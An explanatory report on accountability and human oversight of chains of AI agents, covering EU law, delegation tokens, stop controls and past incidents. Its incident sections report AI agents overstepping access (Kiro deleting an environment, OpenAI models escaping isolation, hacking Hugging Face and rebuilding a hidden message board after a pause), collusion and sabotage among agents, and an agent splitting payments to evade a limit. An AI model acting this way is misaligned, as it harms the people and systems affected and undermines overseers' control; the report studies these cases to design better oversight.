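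Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. That would be the software company if it built the connection to the income checker, or the city if its own staff added it. The original provider must then cooperate. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

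These duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The income company could put that sentence in its terms and withhold information about how its system fails. A careful software company would then look for another supplier, which may be what the legislators wanted, but a careless one would take on a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

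The payroll service falls outside these roles. Gardhouse and colleagues think such tool suppliers may be the hardest part of the many-hands problem, because agents depend on their tools and the Act leaves the suppliers' duties mainly to contracts. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The AI Office may publish model terms for these agreements, but using them is voluntary.

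A written agreement also requires the companies to know they are working together. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) envisage markets where agents advertise tasks and other agents bid for them. If the housing agent picked an income checker from such a market while processing a file, the software company would have no signed agreement with the checker's owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated contracts that set monitoring terms and penalties before the work starts. Until such contracts exist, the city could restrict its agent to suppliers that have already signed an agreement.

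Some errors are hard to notice from inside any one chain. If the income company serves forty cities, each may see only a few odd refusals a month. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information the Act already requires companies to collect. That body could then spot the common supplier.

### Legal attribution and practical control

Under UNESCO's Recommendation, it should always be possible to attribute responsibility to physical persons or existing legal entities. A legislator could satisfy this by making whoever puts an agent to work answerable for everything other agents do on its behalf, however long the chain. The cleaner could then go straight to the city without working out whose agent went wrong, and the city could not send her on to the income company. But the rule would not help the city see the back pay, and its agent could send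 the same request about another applicant the next day.

The OECD's traceability principle comes closer to practical control because AI actors can meet it only by keeping usable records. To explain the €2,200, someone must combine the city's rule, the housing agent's request and the itemised wages, which three different organisations hold. The principle applies to all three organisations but doesn't make any of them responsible for combining the records.

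Contracts can settle who pays in the end. Under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, liability follows the chain of agreements. If A hires B, B hires agent C, and C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims against B, and B then claims against C. B is liable to A even though C made the mistake, which gives B a reason to choose C carefully. But the cleaner is not a party to any of the contracts, and compensation between companies comes after she has gone without support.

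Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a long chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or halt and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would be the one accepting liability. That gives the city a party to claim against but adds no human oversight. Halting lets a person decide what happens next, provided they get enough information. The city might accept a liability guarantee for small rent supplements, but insist on a halt before a household loses support because of an outside agent's finding.

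EU guidance already calls for makers of the most advanced models to give the people responsible for risk the means to manage it. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains that signatories must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities suitable staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements apply within a single company, and no comparable rule would give the city's head of housing access to the income company's calculations.

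### How instructions decay

In the cleaner's case, a constraint disappeared at the first hand-over to another agent. Suppose each hand-over preserves a given constraint 98 percent of the time. The chance that the constraint survives n hand-overs is 0.98^n, or about 90 percent after five. If a mandate contains ten such constraints, the chance that all ten survive is 0.98^(10n).

| Hand-overs | One constraint survives | All ten constraints survive |
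|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% |
| 3 | 94% | 55% |
| 5 | 90% | 36% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the 98 percent and the formula assumes that each loss is independent. The formula overstates the loss if later agents notice gaps and ask about them, and understates it if agents further from the original purpose drop more. Under these assumptions, if all 2,000 of the day's housing decisions passed through five hand-overs, about 192 would reach the last agent without a given constraint. Keeping that constraint in 99 percent of files would require each hand-over to preserve it 99.8 percent of the time.

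Tomašev and colleagues explain such losses with two ideas from research on human organisations. The first is the "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that people carry out without thinking once they accept an authority. Current models behave similarly when they comply with any request that does not trigger a safety rule, so a slightly wrong request can pass down the chain unchallenged. The second is the authority gradient, a term from aviation, where large differences in rank or experience made crews communicate badly. A highly capable agent may act as if its sub-agent has information it never received, and the sub-agent may be less likely to object.

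They want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. The income checker could have asked whether "income" included back pay. But if every such question went to a caseworker, the housing office would soon face approval fatigue again.

The other way to slow the decay is to stop agents from restating constraints in their own words. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain language is too ambiguous to enforce limits by itself. It proposes that a person write the limits in plain language, a language model convert them into formal rules, and the person check those rules before they take effect. The city's rule could then become a fixed field, "one-off payments: exclude", which ordinary software copies unchanged into every income request. The last agent could still misapply the rule, but the length of the chain would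 matter much less.

### Narrower permissions at each hand-over

Preserving instructions does not help if a sub-agent ignores them or an attacker takes over the sub-agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want each agent that delegates to pass on only the part of its own authority that the subtask needs. The housing agent can read registers, write letters and instruct payments, but for the income check it would pass on only permission to read one applicant's wages for three months. If the outside agent followed a malicious instruction hidden in a pay slip, it still could not use the city's authority to make a payment.

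*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for writing such limits into access-control software, also lets authority depend on a condition, expire at a set time, require several people's approval, or be passed on only a fixed number of times. If the city let its agent pass authority on only once, the income company could not use that authority to let an unknown subcontractor read the cleaner's records.

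Spending limits need an extra safeguard. Suppose the housing agent may spend €400 on a file and gives each of ten sub-agents the same limit. No sub-agent has more permission than the housing agent, but together they could spend €4,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that handles this by reserving each amount against an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential.

Narrow permissions would not have prevented the cleaner's refusal, because the income checker read only the records it needed. They limit the damage an agent can do with access it should not have, but the agent can still make mistakes when its access is appropriate.

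### Credentials and identifiers

If an agent uses a caseworker's login, the payroll service cannot tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends an access token, a digital pass, that names both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. South and colleagues build such a system on the technology that already lets people log in to one website with an account from another:

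1. The user proves her identity to a login service and receives a token that represents her.
2. She registers the agent, which gets its own token with information about what it is and what it can do.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It can state the agent's limits, when they expire and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn them.

The payroll service can verify these tokens before it releases wages, so a fraudster's agent could not pass as the city's agent just by claiming to be it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of emerging standards, describes credentials that also bind an agent to its human or organisational owner and leave a record that can be traced to a person.

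A signature proves that someone delegated a task, but not that they understood what would follow. If the housing office issued every token in a caseworker's name, its records would tie thousands of actions a day to someone who had seen almost none of them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When the period ends, the agent loses the right to trade, but Alice still owns it. Similarly, a caseworker could authorise a particular income check while the head of housing remained the agent's registered owner.

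A token of the usual kind works with only one service, so it cannot connect what an agent does at the payroll service with what it does at the tenancy register. Nor can it connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling this gap with agent identifiers. Each identifier would belong to one running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same software can have different users and behave differently. The paper compares the identifier's link to a legal identity with that of a car's number plate. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone has a legitimate claim.

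Identifiers could also carry certificates, for example about how an agent handles personal data. Chan and colleagues cite the discouraging precedent of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others. Identifiers also depend on other parties recognising them, so the first city to adopt them would gain little, while tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions would help it immediately.

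### Records and revocation across the chain

The city has a contract with the software company, which may have one with the income company, which may use suppliers it prefers not to reveal. Monitoring every link directly is therefore often impractical. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check its own sub-agent, sign a report on the result and send it up the chain. The housing agent would then monitor how well the income checker monitors the payroll service, rather than monitoring the service itself. An independent body could certify the income checker's methods.

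In the cleaner's case, every signed report might be accurate. The payroll service supplied complete records, the income checker added them correctly, and the housing agent received the answer to its question. The same limit applies to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof would confirm that the payments used average €2,200, but it would not show that they were the wrong payments to use.

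To find the error, the city needs the original request and the itemised wages, or at least a report that lists one-off payments separately. The AI Act requires the city to keep logs only if they are under its control, so the contracts would have to require the income company to keep its part of the record for as long as an applicant can appeal, and to produce it if she does.

The city must also be able to withdraw the authority it has delegated if it discovers a serious fault. Tomašev and colleagues want software to cancel active tokens along the whole chain when a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. This works only if each sub-agent's credential depends on the one above it and every service checks whether a token is still valid. A service that skips the check will accept a cancelled token until it expires, which is a good reason to issue tokens that last only minutes.

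After revocation, the income company keeps any wage records it has copied unless the contract requires it to delete them, and refusals based on its figures stay in force until the office finds and corrects them.

### Evidence from large agent teams

Some teams of agents are already far larger than anything the housing office would need. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. If all of them ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, and a person watching one agent at a time would need more than 500 years of full-time work to follow it. Mathematicians can rely on the result without following that work because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a proof in Lean, a language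 that lets a computer check every step.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic controlled a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, without a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999. Each worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access, and could reach the shared files and database only through a gateway that Anthropic controlled. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions.

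The agents used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. This mattered because Claude's first attempts in an earlier version of the project had failed when agents lost track of what the others had done. A shared record could also help the housing office, since every sub-agent could read the city's rule directly.

But one company ran all 1,000 agents, whereas the housing chain crosses several companies and no single gateway covers it. The mathematical task was also unusually easy to verify. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing work until someone or something can check each part. An income check can nearly meet that standard if the request defines income exactly, but a judgment about whether a family's circumstances justify an exception to the rules cannot.

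Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a defined input and output, but struggle when they deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This is a reason for the two companies' agents to use a fixed form for income requests rather than an open-ended conversation.

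Putting another agent in charge is not a dependable solution either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a follow-up to Anthropic's vending machine experiment that used improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO". Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The software company's own tests could likewise overstate how well its system will work for the city. Before launch, the city should test the whole chain, including the income company's agent, on files whose correct outcome it already knows. At least one of those files should contain back pay.

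## What oversight means when agents act faster than review

Tests before launch cannot catch every fault, so people also need a way to stop agents that go wrong. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers must be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state and reverse its output. Both take time, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime.

### How much an agent does before it stops

The number of actions an agent completes before a halt takes effect is

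N = r × (d + c + s)

where r is the number of actions per second, d is the time in seconds to detect a problem, c the time to decide what to do, and s the time to stop the agent.

Suppose the city changes its rent table every January, and the housing agent then recalculates the supplements of 36,000 households at 20 a second. This year it reads the wrong column. A caseworker notices odd figures after 30 seconds and spends 50 seconds checking them and deciding to stop the run, and the software takes another 10 seconds to halt. The agent sets 1,800 wrong supplements in those 90 seconds. The whole run takes half an hour, so it would finish before a caseworker returned from lunch.

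The city can repair most of this by restoring the old amounts before the next monthly payment. But suppose that in 2 percent of cases the agent also emails the landlord to say that his tenant's support is about to fall. By the time the agent stops, it has sent 36 of these emails, and the city cannot undo the disclosure. If a share q of the agent's N actions is irreversible, qN actions cannot be repaired. That share can grow while people deliberate, because a bank can cancel a payment instruction only before carrying it out.

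If the stop button worked in one second instead of ten, it would prevent 180 wrong supplements. Deciding to press it in five seconds instead of fifty would prevent 900. Detection can matter more than either, because if the first sign of trouble is a tenant's phone call the next morning, the agent will have finished before anyone presses the button.

### Why stopping needs a trigger and a safe state

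A caseworker can hardly tell in five seconds whether falling supplements are a fault or the intended effect of the new table, unless someone has worked out beforehand what a fault would look like. The city could estimate from last year's files that about 4 percent of supplements should fall, and require the run to stop if more than 10 percent of the first 200 do. It should also decide who may stop the run without asking a manager, since a caseworker who fears blame for a needless halt will probably wait. The 10 percent limit would catch a misread column but not a fault that wrongly cuts one supplement in a thousand.

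Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that Article 14 treats stopping as straightforward, when an agent that places orders or executes transactions may have no clearly defined safe state to return to. Restoring a system to an earlier state, or rollback, requires a record of that state and control over everything the agent has changed.

The city can undo an agent's changes to its own database because it keeps earlier data and controls the system. Restoring last night's copy would also erase the new address a caseworker entered this morning, so a log that lets staff undo individual changes is better than a full copy. The city doesn't control the bank or the landlord's mailbox, so there it can only compensate by making a second payment or sending a correction, and the landlord may still believe the first email.

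Sometimes correcting an action cannot restore the earlier state. If the agent ends a family's temporary accommodation at noon and another family moves in at two, correcting the record at three does not free the room. For applicants who need a bed that night, a safe state would also have to include caseworkers taking over the open files.

### Controls that act before a person can

If people cannot respond in time, the city can slow the agent, limit what each action can do, keep actions reversible for longer, or let software stop the run.

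| Control | What it changes | In the January run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Fewer actions before a halt | Two supplements a second, so 180 in 90 seconds | The run takes five hours |
| Value limit | Less harm per action | No supplement falls by more than €50 without a caseworker | Many small errors get through |
| Staged execution | Fewer people exposed to a new fault | First 100 households, then 1,000, then the rest, with checks in between | The first households may not resemble the later ones |
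| Holding period | Actions stay reversible for longer | New amounts and letters wait for a day | It helps only if someone checks them meanwhile |
| Reversible default | A smaller irreversible share | The old amount continues where records conflict | The city may have to reclaim overpayments |
| Automatic circuit breaker | No time lost while a person decides | The run halts if more than 20 of the first 200 supplements fall | It stops some sound runs and misses rare faults |
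| Human confirmation | No action until a person agrees | A caseworker approves each email to a landlord | Too many requests lead to careless approval |

The agent processes the first 200 households in ten seconds. If the circuit breaker trips then and the software takes its usual ten seconds to halt, the fault affects at most 400 households instead of 1,800.

A holding period works differently. If every action waits h seconds before it takes effect, and people need T seconds to detect the problem, decide and stop the agent, the number that take effect is

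r × max(0, T − h)

With T at 90 seconds, a one-minute hold reduces the 1,800 wrong supplements to 600, and a 90-second hold reduces them to zero. This assumes that the fault is visible during the hold. If the city learns of it only when tenants open their letters, the hold has already ended and prevents none of the errors. Someone therefore has to check a few of the waiting files, or software has to compare them with last year's.

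In the January run, a one-day hold makes almost no difference to the city, because the next payment is weeks away. The agent's speed saves computing time, but no tenant benefits from having a new amount at ten in the morning rather than the next day. The same hold would seriously harm someone applying for a bed that night.

Confirmation is practical only if the city reserves it for the few steps that nobody can undo. The full run would produce 720 emails to landlords, and approving them at one minute each would take twelve hours. The city could also ask why the agent sends them at all.

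### What trading firms must do

Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for years. In algorithmic trading, software decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the controls that investment firms must have, in far more specific terms than the AI Act.

Before an order reaches the market, automatic checks must block or cancel it if its price is outside set limits, and block it if its value or volume is too large. Another limit applies to the number of messages a firm sends to the market. Firms must also count how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the system switches itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

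A firm may submit an order that these controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. This rule would be useful in the housing office, where an impatient manager might otherwise raise a limit for one difficult case and leave it raised.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. An agent taking 20 actions a second would complete 100 actions in that time, so even this strict rule depends on the automatic limits that come before it.

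Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. It does not undo completed trades, so the regulation also requires plans for managing outstanding orders and positions. Firms must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and they test these arrangements every year. The regulation therefore treats stopping the software and dealing with what it has already done as separate tasks. Article 14, which refers to a "safe state", leaves providers to work out that distinction themselves.

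### What happened at Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost control of the software that routed its orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013), a faulty update had triggered an old, defective function that Knight had never removed. The software no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, it sent over four million orders, nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

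Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm lacked adequate controls to compare orders leaving the router with those entering it, and it had not linked the account receiving the trades to automatic limits on the firm's overall exposure. The SEC also criticized Knight's procedures for guiding staff through a serious incident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

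Knight's loss shows what can happen without effective controls. Citigroup's London trading arm provides better evidence of how controls perform, because some worked and others failed within the same quarter of an hour. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a trader there meant to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022 but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion.

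The software put 711 warnings in a single pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the order, and further automatic checks stopped another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that divided it into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. While it was selling, other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. After 14 minutes, the trader cancelled what was left. By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

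The people responsible for monitoring contributed very little. One desk had handed over its real-time monitoring eight minutes before the mistake because of staff leave, and the desk that took over did not escalate any of the 284 information alerts. Another team escalated the incident by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

The market could never have absorbed an order of $442.6 billion, so it would be misleading to credit the controls with saving that much. But the hard blocks worked without anyone's attention, and dividing the rest of the order into small pieces gave the trader time to notice the mistake. The warnings failed because he could dismiss them without reading them. Citigroup still lost $48 million, and several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. A hard limit on the total value of a basket of shares would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's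 New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had none.

Controls also deteriorate. At the start of the pandemic, when markets became volatile, Citigroup had loosened one of the limits that suspended live orders, and it had not checked since whether the limit was still effective. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets supervisor, reviewed firms' controls after the 2022 crash. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had controls that applied to orders before they reached the market, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". A review of compliance cannot establish how many errors the controls prevent, so the evidence that they work still comes largely from incidents like Citigroup's.

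### Where the comparison with trading fails

Harm in trading can be measured in money, so a firm can set a maximum order value in euros and compare an order's price with the last market price. The housing office has no equivalent figure for a disclosed address or a night without shelter. It can count refusals and cap payments, but these measures cover only part of what the agent can do wrong.

A firm that has bought unwanted shares can also usually resell them at a loss. The exchange may help, because *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility and a policy on cancelling orders and transactions. A housing agent's emails, payments and register searches don't go through a comparable venue, so no outside body can pause them all or declare them void.

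ESMA warns that a trader might evade a hard block by slicing a large order into smaller ones. An ordinary trading algorithm would do this only if someone had programmed it to, but an AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it by itself. If the housing agent cannot pay €800, it might try two payments of €400, so a limit on single payments is not enough.

Trading rules show that legislators can write exact requirements for fast software. The EU specifies how quickly a trading firm's alerts must appear, even though AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, according to ESMA. The EU sets no such time limit for an agent that can refuse a family shelter.

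### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service failed after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report.

Amazon disputes the newspaper's explanation. It blames user error, a misconfigured role that granted the wrong access, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. If Amazon's account is right, Gardhouse and Oueslati greatly overstate the incident's extent when they call it a "regional outage".

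The two explanations are compatible, since an agent can choose a drastic step that was possible only because a person gave it access. The access matters more for oversight, because deleting an environment takes one command and a stop button is useless once the command has run. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which involves a second person before any action is taken. A reversible default would also help. The software could disable the old environment and keep it for a week before a separate step deleted it.

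### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI was running them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do this, but better evidence of how people respond.

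The agents carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. That averages about one action every 25 seconds over five days, roughly 500 times slower than the housing agent in the January run. The total was high mainly because nobody stopped the agents for days.

OpenAI had received an earlier warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In terms of the model above, OpenAI had detected a problem, and the delay came from the decision not to stop the test. The company has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier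 response".

A rule for stopping agents also needs a condition for restarting them, such as an explanation of the fault that someone outside the project has accepted. In early July, OpenAI's tests paused after the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board, which another internal team had seen in May. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after another alert, and connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

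The other company, Hugging Face, responded faster once it had noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The first models the company tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff switched to a model they could run themselves. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

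Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials, but rolling back the systems could not recover what the agents had taken. According to Axios, the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool, which is a good reason to keep monitors and circuit breakers on systems the agent cannot reach.

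OpenAI now wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". It is unclear whether the AI Act could require such safeguards for models still in testing. Soares found that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to those models.

### Life-and-death decisions at speed

UNESCO's Recommendation reserves life-and-death decisions for people. The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, strained that principle. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence data and helps staff choose targets and weapons. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average, according to Washington Post figures cited by Air Force Times.

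The rate alone does not prove that people approved strikes without thinking. If a hundred teams worked in parallel, each would have had nearly two and a half hours per target, and planners may have prepared many targets before the war. The pace also fell later. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about one every four minutes. The quality of oversight depends on how long someone with the power to refuse spent on each target and what information they had.

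One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab, next to a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) reports that it killed at least 175 people, most of them children. US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the military had based the coordinates on outdated intelligence that did not show the school.

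Accounts differ on what part the AI played. Air Force Times describes Anthropic's model Claude as embedded in Maven, where it ranked targets "semi-autonomously" and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Defense One (2026) argues that reports centred on Claude misunderstand its role in a much larger system. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in selecting the target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

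The AI Act would not settle any of this, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. UNESCO's rule on life-and-death decisions has no such exclusion, but it is voluntary. Responsibility for the strike falls mainly under the laws of war. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute examines whether commanders could still be criminally responsible under those laws if the strike was a mistake.

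If a person approved the Minab strike, the military may have formally satisfied UNESCO's rule. But a meaningful decision would have required enough time to check the target, which depends partly on staffing. If a proper check took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. With fewer people, the military would have to carry out fewer strikes.

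More time with the same outdated intelligence would not have been enough. The reviewer would have needed an independent source, such as a recent satellite image, and the authority to hold the strike until she had seen it.

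## Whose agency the principles protect

A reviewer with enough time, an independent source and the authority to refuse can control what an agent does, but that control does not necessarily give anyone else a say. Suppose the housing office tells its agent to close any application if the applicant does not answer an email within 24 hours. The agent follows the instruction exactly, and caseworkers can read every file and stop the agent at any time. But an applicant who lost her phone along with her flat has no influence over the result.

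In November 2026, the European Commission's advisers called for protecting human agency. DG Humana asked whether they meant the agency of the operator, the overseer or the person the system acts on. In its hypothetical example, a housing clerk has forty minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each. She can change any applicant's rank, but the applicants have no way to tell her anything.

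The AI Act does not close this gap. As Corrêa and colleagues point out, the 2019 ethics guidelines connected oversight with human autonomy, but the Act names only reducing risks as its purpose. A provider could comply with Article 14 and still leave everyone involved with less say than before.

Agency means something different for each group. Users need to understand what they are handing over to the agent and be able to take it back. Affected people, such as housing applicants, need to know that an agent is deciding, learn the reasons for the decision and reach a human who can change it. The public needs a say in which decisions the city hands over to agents.

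### What an applicant can demand

The applicant's best protection is in data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of rent support qualifies. The article allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

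A public benefit is not normally a contract, and a family that needs a bed tonight is hardly free to refuse consent. The city therefore needs a law that authorises its agent's decisions. If a file contains health data, such as a disability that requires a ground-floor flat, Article 22(4) sets stricter conditions.

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened these protections in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A city without an authorising law would therefore breach it the first time its agent refused an applicant, whether or not the applicant complained.

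The court also held that an authorising law must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. Article 22(3) lists those rights only for decisions based on contract or consent. Corrêa and colleagues illustrate one reason human involvement matters with the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that he is caring for his siblings. A caseworker can likewise consider circumstances that the application form doesn't cover.

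### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

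The CJEU rejected that argument. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, provided that the score plays a determining role in what happens next. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

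A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depends on this factual finding about how banks behave. A score that lenders weighed against much other evidence might not be a decision. Likewise, if the housing office made a caseworker confirm each refusal and she confirmed 398 of every 400, a court could conclude that the agent had made the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision also still falls within Article 22 if the human involvement is only a token gesture.

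The ruling is also relevant to the hospital cleaner whose back pay raised her reported income to €2,200. If the city refuses everyone above €2,000, the outside company's figure determines the result at least as strongly as a SCHUFA score. A company that sells such figures on its own account may therefore be making automated decisions itself, in which case it would have to give her an explanation. If it only processes data on the city's instructions, the city must explain the decision.

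### A refusal made of many small steps

An agent can also reach a refusal without any single step determining it. Suppose the city offers flats to households with at least 70 points. One household would have had 74, but six steps in the agent's trajectory each deducted a point, leaving it with 68. For example, one sub-agent discounted a landlord's reference, and another treated a gap between tenancies as a sign of instability. Correcting any single step would raise the total only to 69, which is still too low.

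Under the SCHUFA test, probably none of the six deductions counts as a decision, but the final refusal does, so Article 22 still protects the household. A letter that gives one "main reason" for the refusal would mislead the household. In a 2025 case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. The city could tell this household that it would have qualified if any two of the six deductions had not been made, and list all six so that the household could dispute them.

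Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to explanation, which applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of one of these systems, and the decision significantly affects a person who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

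Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even if a caseworker genuinely made the final choice. Like parts of Article 14, it is written for a deployer that receives an output and then decides. The sensible reading is that the city decides through its agent, since otherwise people would be owed less explanation as the city automated more. The requirement to explain the "main elements" of a decision is weaker, and a city might argue that these don't include six small deductions.

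Article 86 does not entitle her to review by a human who can change the result, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. She probably cannot use it before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk classification that the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed. Until then she has the GDPR and whatever rights of appeal national law provides.

### Whether the EU's reforms change Article 22

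The amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 22, but the Digital Omnibus, a second bill that the Commission proposed in November 2025, might. The Commission's version, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" where one of the three exceptions applies. The Commission also wanted to let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

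EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The practical change is smaller than the objection suggests, because the new text would still allow automated decisions "only where" an exception applied. But the SCHUFA ruling interprets the existing wording, so changing it would give companies a reason to litigate the question again.

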